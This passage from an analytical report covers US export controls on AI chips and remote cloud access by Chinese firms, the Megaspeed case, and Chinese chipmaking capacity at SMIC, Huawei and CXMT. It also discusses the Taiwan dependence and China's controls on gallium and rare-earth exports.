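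Dropping the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence for chips that Chinese companies bought for their own data centres abroad. BIS had required one since November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had folded that requirement into a worldwide licensing system that BIS no longer enforced. BIS waited a year to confirm that the requirement still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* of 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody has established how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep running the chips they had, and it did not address renting.

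### How much of China's compute this supplies

The most widely cited estimates come from the Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls. The institute expected remote access to supply about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. For the end of 2027, it forecast nearly a third from remote access and another 7% from smuggling, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

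The institute adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and remotely rented capacity, all in H100 equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of the South China Morning Post's coverage, reports that the institute expects the total to rise from 4.6 million in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rented capacity grows from 1 million (22% of the total) to 2.8 million (32%). The forecast predates the November 2026 rule, so the 2027 figures don't account for it.

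Other estimates differ a good deal. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts remote access at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third, but it revised the figure after building a new model of Chinese compute.

| Estimate | Date it describes | Remote access | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
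| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Not estimated | About a third |
| ChinaTalk, first model | April 2026 | More than a third | – |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About a fifth | – |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 | About a quarter | – |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 | Nearly a third | 7% |

The two smuggling figures are similar in absolute terms. Seven per cent of 8.8 million is about 600,000 H100 equivalents, which is near Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025. The smuggled share falls mainly because the total grows. But the institute's figure implies little further smuggling in 2026 and 2027, unless the institute started from a lower estimate than Epoch AI's.

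All these numbers are uncertain because no public register records who rents which chips, and smugglers hide their sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these two gaps as the main reasons its own total might be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Rentals inside the United States are even harder to count. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute.

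Rented chips probably matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk raises the rented share to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, when it counts only compute that could train the most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China. If he is right, the companies either rented the chips or got smuggled ones. His evidence, a technical "fingerprint" in the models, cannot show which. The distinction is legally important because renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia was widely thought to be lawful at the time.

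### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, shows how hard it can be to tell renting out computing power abroad from diverting chips to China. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but public evidence doesn't establish whether any did, or how many.

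The Commerce and Justice departments published their own chronology in November 2026, which ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

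In November 2026 Singapore confirmed that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may then have been sent elsewhere. Malaysia said it was also looking into re-exports. The American departments still said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred."

The Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have applied to every supplier, not just Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been slow to restrict the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was due to trade diplomacy rather than a lack of evidence.

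The case became a political crisis when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Alice Huang. American officials reportedly believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, but this remains an allegation. The scandal put pressure on the Commerce Department to act, and within days BIS issued a rule on remote access that had been delayed for months.

### The rule of November 2026

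BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

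"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. A 100-billion-parameter model that 10,000 H100s could train in 17 days would take about seven and a half months to train on 760. Without a licence, a company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a service or train a modest model, but not enough for a frontier training run.

BIS also adds up compute across data centres that work as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that facilities are "linked" if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though that would suit inference better than training.

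An exporter must find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre refuses to answer, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement also applies when the remote access is used to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

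An operator abroad that switches a large block of chips from local customers to Chinese ones needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS will decide case by case, and it has not published the factors it will weigh.

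Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, no matter who the data centre serves, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

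The rule has some large exemptions. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, though companies must report their use of this exemption to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). ByteDance has an obvious use for the exemption because TikTok, which it owns, recommends videos. The same chips can also train language models, so an operator would have to check what its customer is running. Data centres inside the United States also appear to fall outside the rule, because a domestic sale to an American company is not an export.

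### The legal dispute and the bills in Congress

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It also claims that the 2023 wording already prohibited these rentals. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about past deployments as contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that computing services fell outside the rules. BIS's claim could expose companies to penalties for contracts they signed when they believed renting was legal.

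BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export control law to remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November. If it became law, data centre operators would find it much harder to challenge the rule in court.

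Senators have also proposed requiring Commerce to track AI chips after export. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This check could reveal that servers declared for Malaysia had moved to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting them in Malaysia, so tracking cannot replace ownership checks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

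### Whether the United States will enforce it

The extra paperwork looks manageable, since BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. Detection will be harder, because the agency depends on operators to identify customers who may hide behind shell companies. It has some advantages with the biggest users, because frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and few operators can supply both. Those operators also need Nvidia's next generation of chips, so future restrictions could hurt them more than a fine. Small rentals and smuggling will probably be harder to stop.

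The political will to enforce the rule is less certain. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement from the agency that has to enforce it. A week later, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China. ChinaTalk considers enforcement in doubt as a result. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would read Huang's return as proof that Trump believes in technology exports to China.

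China's Ministry of Commerce objected that the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and it warned of unspecified countermeasures but did not use its mineral controls to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how much the rule harmed Chinese companies.

That harm may already be starting. Feng cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu was late with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, and that the restrictions could delay the model into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain the whole delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas compute. Any licences BIS grants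 before the February deadline would reduce that effect.

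## Who can make advanced chips

China has companies that can design good AI chips, but its factories struggle to make them cheaply and in large numbers. Until 2020, Huawei could send its designs to TSMC. To replace TSMC, a Chinese factory has to print very fine features without EUV machines, keep the share of working chips high, and get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Why fabrication is the hardest step to copy

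An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, which turn into a hot plasma and give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML, and each takes months to make and align. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that one machine has more than 100,000 components. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that dominated lithography before ASML, never mastered EUV. A factory also needs masks, protective films and photoresists that suit the light and work together.

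Without EUV, a factory can still print fine features by splitting one pattern across several exposures on an older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure needs its own coating and etching and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one. The additional passes cost money and create more chances to ruin a chip. If 99% of chips survived each pass, about 90% would still work after ten passes and about 67% after forty.

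The share of working chips on a wafer is called the yield, and it feeds directly into the price of each chip:

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on older machines at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The example below uses those yields with invented wafer costs, which assume that multi-patterning adds 30%.

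| | With EUV | With repeated DUV exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wafer | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Chips on the wafer | 100 | 100 |
| Yield | 80% | 40% |
| Working chips | 80 | 40 |
| Cost per working chip | $125 | $325 |

The same design costs 2.6 times as much, and the factory needs twice as many wafers to fill an order. A government can cover the extra cost with subsidies, but adding factory capacity is harder.

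Larger chips have lower yields, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, yield equals e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. If a chip of 400 square millimetres has a yield of 40%, one of 665 square millimetres from the same factory would have a yield of about 22%. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon (called dies) of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it expected to rely much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and less on dies from TSMC.

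SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. This makes it harder to improve the yield, because engineers who adjust the process have to wait longer for the finished chips.

HBM is hard to make for different reasons. The manufacturer drills thousands of tiny vertical channels through memory chips, fills them with metal, and stacks the chips. A single bad layer or connection can spoil the whole stack.

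### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC's best process in mass production, which it calls N+3, packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's count. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips packs about 224 million. SMIC's next process should add only about 20%. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. A Chinese industry analyst is much more optimistic, saying in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the gap with the frontier is no longer wide. The article, from a state newspaper, supports this mainly with SMIC's record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, which shows strong demand but is weak evidence of how small SMIC can make its transistors.

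The Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. It comes in two versions because Huawei is short of HBM. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory, which it reads at 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second and suits decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer and memory speed matters most.

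Estimates of Huawei's output agree fairly well:

| Source | Period | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000 made |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 made |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 made |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 572,000 shipped in China |
| Epoch AI | All of 2026 (forecast) | 1.5 million made |

The SemiAnalysis figures come from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Huawei's shipments, as counted by the market research firm IDC, made up 28% of the Chinese market, behind Nvidia's 34% (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which would require shipping about 930,000 in the second half of the year.

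Even 1.5 million Huawei chips would provide little computing power compared with Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that they would equal 880,000 H100s, and it expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Software probably widens the gap in practice, because Huawei's programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's and leave more of each chip idle.

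Huawei's answer is to connect more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends in one fast network, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 chips. In September 2026 Huawei said customers had installed more than 1,000 such systems built on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. That would take about 384,000 chips, which is plausible given that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025 alone. Huawei claims that its next chip, the Ascend 960, is three quarters ahead of schedule and will double performance in early 2027, but nobody outside the company can check that yet. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package, which depends on yield.

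### Whether memory or factory capacity holds Huawei back

Chan (2026) told a House committee that China's main bottleneck in the near term is factory capacity for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI say it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a rough calculation supports them. Epoch AI's forecast includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 dies of that size, and about 57 of them would work at a 40% yield. Huawei would then need some 37,500 wafers a year, or a little over 3,000 a month.

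SMIC can make many more than that. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 advanced wafers a month for 2026, and call this conservative. ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the whole country, under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years. It doesn't give the period. The figure is probably monthly, because 20,000 wafers a year would not cover the Ascend 950s alone, though Chan takes it as yearly. If so, the Ascends need less than a fifth of China's capacity. Phone chips and rival AI chips use some of the rest.

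The memory company CXMT is China's main hope for HBM. Patel and colleagues predicted that it would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. In a newer, similar estimate, Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. The rest of Huawei's 2026 output depends on slower memory (750,000 chips), foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025 (430,000), and newly smuggled HBM (80,000).

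Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. That forecast now looks too low because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a use for it in prefill. The HBM shortage still limits what kind of chip Huawei can build. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

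CXMT's results don't show how fast this will change. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times that of a year earlier. The company credited new capacity and high prices during a worldwide memory shortage. The revenue can pay for HBM lines, but the shortage also makes ordinary memory very profitable, so CXMT gives up more income for every wafer it switches to HBM.

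### China's own machines and the money behind them

Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Local suppliers are further behind in lithography. The Russian outlet CNews cites a report by The Information that Chinese manufacturers planned to build five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and SMIC needs them for its advanced chips. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, so replacing them at 20 a year would take at least 17 years.

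Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-backed toolmaker, claims that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in commercial factories and are in working order over 92% of the time. It made the claim while showing a model of a new "dry" lithography machine, a type that lacks the water layer used in immersion machines and prints coarser features. Even if the claim is accurate, it is little help in judging whether Chinese companies can replace ASML's immersion machines.

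China's EUV programme has built a prototype machine but has not yet produced chips with it. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, summarizes a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, completed the prototype in early 2025. The team used parts from older machines, some bought at auction. The prototype generates EUV light, but its optics are less accurate than Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Even then, the machine would have to run all day at a reasonable cost. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that a system fit for mass production is unlikely within the next decade.

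China still has far to go on the light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the Chinese company Langdao Silex claims an output of just over 15 watts. The company showed the source switched off, and the figure seems to be the power at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb much of the light. Early versions of a later ASML machine had 125 to 150 watts left after that loss. This was still too weak for high-volume production, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so the factory makes fewer chips per hour.

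The Chinese state pays for much of this work, mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total is roughly $100 billion, nearly twice as much as the American CHIPS Act provides. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Big Fund buys stakes in companies and expects some of the money back. They also leave out local subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans. Patel and colleagues say the 2024 round put $2 billion into CXMT.

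### How the controls on chipmaking tools work

American export controls depend on both the tool and the factory that will use it. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send many tools and parts to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and Americans have needed permission to work for those factories. The Entity List adds restrictions on particular companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September.

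The system depends on three governments acting at about the same time, and they rarely do. When Washington announces new limits, it usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies and expects their governments to follow. Patel and colleagues found that the matching rules often come six months later or never. Chinese factories use the gap to place rush orders, and American toolmakers lose the business to their Japanese rivals. Goods can also reach China through a third country, because Japan and the Netherlands have no matching rules on re-exports.

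Stockpiling has been effective. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have enough of these machines for three years of expansion. Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung delivered 7 million stacks to China that month. They count 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

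Older machines are the hardest gap in the export controls to close because they have so many ordinary uses. ASML's NXT:1980 can print the coarser features of a car chip, but with repeated exposures it can also make 7-nanometre-class AI chips. The controls allowed it into China, including some SMIC factories. A licensing officer can check which factory buys the machine, but the factory can later change what it makes, or the machine can be moved. Huawei has also built a network of chip factories through affiliated companies, not all of which are under export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that this network spent $7.3 billion on tools in 2024, making Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer.

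A stockpiled machine still needs spare parts, software updates and engineers. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped its maintenance. Maintenance is the main target of the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a ban on selling immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and a presumption of denial on tools, parts and servicing for five companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, another chip manufacturer. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States applied its own to their companies, though in December Hindustan Times gave the period as eight months.

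The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over foreign companies unacceptable. ASML's finance chief said a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, so a ban on DUV sales would tighten the supply of those chips. If ASML's engineers left, a Chinese toolmaker could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. But only 20 Chinese machines are planned for 2027, so a servicing ban would probably hurt China's output for several years before what the toolmaker learned could make up for the loss. In early December 2026, Congress was deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

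### Why Beijing holds back Nvidia's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's comment about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had angered senior officials. Avoiding the H20 also made commercial sense, because the chip was good at running finished models, and Huawei could compete most easily in that part of the market.

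In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

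By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies clearly wanted more, since the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

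The chips in Hong Kong, counted as one H100 equivalent each, amount to about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Beijing is giving up a great deal of compute to protect its own chipmakers. It limits the loss by letting in some H200s for training and telling companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference, which gives Huawei a large market for the work its chips do best. The policy still leaves some room for Nvidia, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

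### Did American denial speed up substitution?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted anything, so its goal of replacing foreign chips cannot have come from American controls. The state backed Hua Hong in the 1990s, and SMIC opened in 2000. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030 and launched the first Big Fund. Made in China 2025 followed, three years before the ban on ZTE.

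Chan argues that the measures against Huawei from 2019 and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear." Chinese state media make the same argument, for example in Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, though they have an obvious interest in telling Americans that the controls have backfired. Market shares fit the argument. Before 2023, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best products and mostly did, despite official encouragement to buy local, and Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market. By 2025, Chinese chips had 41%. The AI boom and government pressure on buyers also contributed, so the figures cannot show how much of the change was due to the controls.

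When Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing held the chips at the border. Chinese purchases should have surged if American restrictions were still the main reason China was replacing foreign chips with its own. Selling chips to China in 2026 evidently does not persuade its government to abandon domestic suppliers, though it might have slowed those suppliers in 2019, before Chinese leaders had seen Washington cut off Huawei.

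Controls on finished chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, while controls on HBM and lithography machines make it harder for Huawei to serve them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with the 300,000 they expected without it. Their estimate is probably too high because it assumes that SMIC would devote far more of its capacity to AI chips, but even half that number would have changed the Chinese market. The claim that controls speed up China's switch to domestic suppliers is therefore much stronger for chips than for tools and memory, at least over the next few years.

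### Taiwan, Arizona and the risk of war

American companies, too, depend on foreign suppliers, especially in Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and South Korea had the other 31%. Many people still quote their earlier figure of 92% for Taiwan, which is for 2019. For AI chips, dependence on Taiwan is higher than either figure, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC.

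The journalist Craig Addison argued in his book *Silicon Shield* (2001) that this dependence protects Taiwan. An invasion would cut off the chips that China's own factories need, and it would damage the American economy enough to give Washington a strong reason to intervene. Invaders could not simply take over TSMC's business, because its factories need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers.

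Critics doubt that chips matter so much to Beijing's decisions. The Communist Party's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a government ready to risk war with the United States might also accept a chip shortage. Export controls also weaken the shield, because China has less to lose in a war if it already cannot buy TSMC's best AI chips. It will have even less to lose as SMIC improves. But the shield has not disappeared. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC still makes processors for the Chinese phone companies Xiaomi and Oppo.

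TSMC is moving some advanced production to Arizona. It began making 4-nanometre chips there in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment to $165 billion. It intends to start 3-nanometre production there in 2027 and to add newer processes later. This reduces American dependence on Taiwan only slowly, because TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan first. The first Nvidia chips made in Arizona also had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. In the 2024 industry forecast, Taiwan was expected to have 47% of the most advanced capacity in 2032 and the United States 28%.

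The Arizona factories could raise or lower the risk of war. Many Taiwanese worry that once the United States can make its own chips, it will be less willing to defend the island, which might tempt Beijing to attack. But an American president who does not fear an immediate chip shortage would have less reason to give in to a Chinese blockade. Both effects are probably small for now, because the United States would still lose most of its supply of new AI chips in a war.

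The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI and were getting there with chips from TSMC, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Chinese leaders would have to believe that AGI was near and would let the United States dominate China, but Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. They would also have to think an attack would work. Chips already installed in American data centres would keep running after TSMC stopped production, so an attack shortly before AGI would probably come too late to prevent it. An attack several years earlier would do more to slow American companies, but Chinese leaders would then have much weaker evidence that AGI was coming.

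## China's export controls on rare earths and other minerals

Between 2023 and 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) restricted exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and then of rare earths. These markets are small, so China gives up little money when it refuses to sell. The United States, for example, imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. By contrast, Nvidia and ASML can lose billions when their governments restrict sales to China.

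### Why refining and magnet-making matter more than mining

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of their consumption by value, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, a review by the International Energy Agency. The strongest magnets consist mainly of iron, boron and the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, so that the magnet keeps its strength in a hot motor.

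A mine crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. Separating the rare earths from each other is harder because they are almost identical chemically. A refinery typically runs the dissolved metals through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each separating them slightly further, until it has a pure oxide of each element. Other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys, grind the alloys to powder, and press and heat the powder into magnets. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them, and made 94% of the magnets, up from about 50% in 2005.

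The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, second only to China's 270,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026), the country exports more rare-earth concentrate than it imports, but it relied on imports for 67% of the compounds and metals it used that year. For heavy rare earths, Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, puts the figure at 100%. Opening another American mine without a refinery would mostly give other countries more ore to process.

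Most gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, an aluminium ore that contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 900,000 kilograms (Schnebele, *Gallium*, 2026). Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it between 2013 and 2016. Together with South Korea and Ukraine, they may still have enough idle capacity to make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what American industry uses. China's dominance therefore depends more on the price of gallium than on where the ore is found.

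### Where the minerals go

Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride can handle higher frequencies or more power than silicon, so manufacturers use them in radar and satellite communications. Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many military uses. Germanium is used in infrared lenses, optical fibre and the solar cells of many satellites, and antimony hardens the lead in ammunition. Samarium-cobalt magnets keep their strength at temperatures that would weaken other magnets, so they are useful in missiles and aircraft.

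Advanced chips contain little or no rare-earth material, but the factories that make them need it. Their machines contain rare-earth magnets, and some deposition tools use rare-earth "targets," pieces of metal that the tool bombards so that atoms fly off and coat the wafer. Data centres also use rare-earth magnets, for example in hard drives and cooling fans.

### From gallium licences to a ban

China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, ten months after the first broad American chip controls. Exporters had to name a committed end user, which made it hard for traders outside China to rebuild their stocks. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) shows that the price of gallium inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024.

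On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, China's Ministry of Commerce issued stricter export controls of its own. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) bans exports of all dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. It also bans nearly all sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightens checks on graphite. The ministry threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed Chinese material on to an American buyer.

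The gallium ban was in force for about ten months of 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms. The average price rose by about 30%, to $580 a kilogram. Canada, Japan and Germany had supplied two-thirds of American imports in the preceding years, but none of them makes much primary gallium. Much of the metal therefore probably came from China through other countries, though some may have come from old stocks or recycled scrap.

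### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

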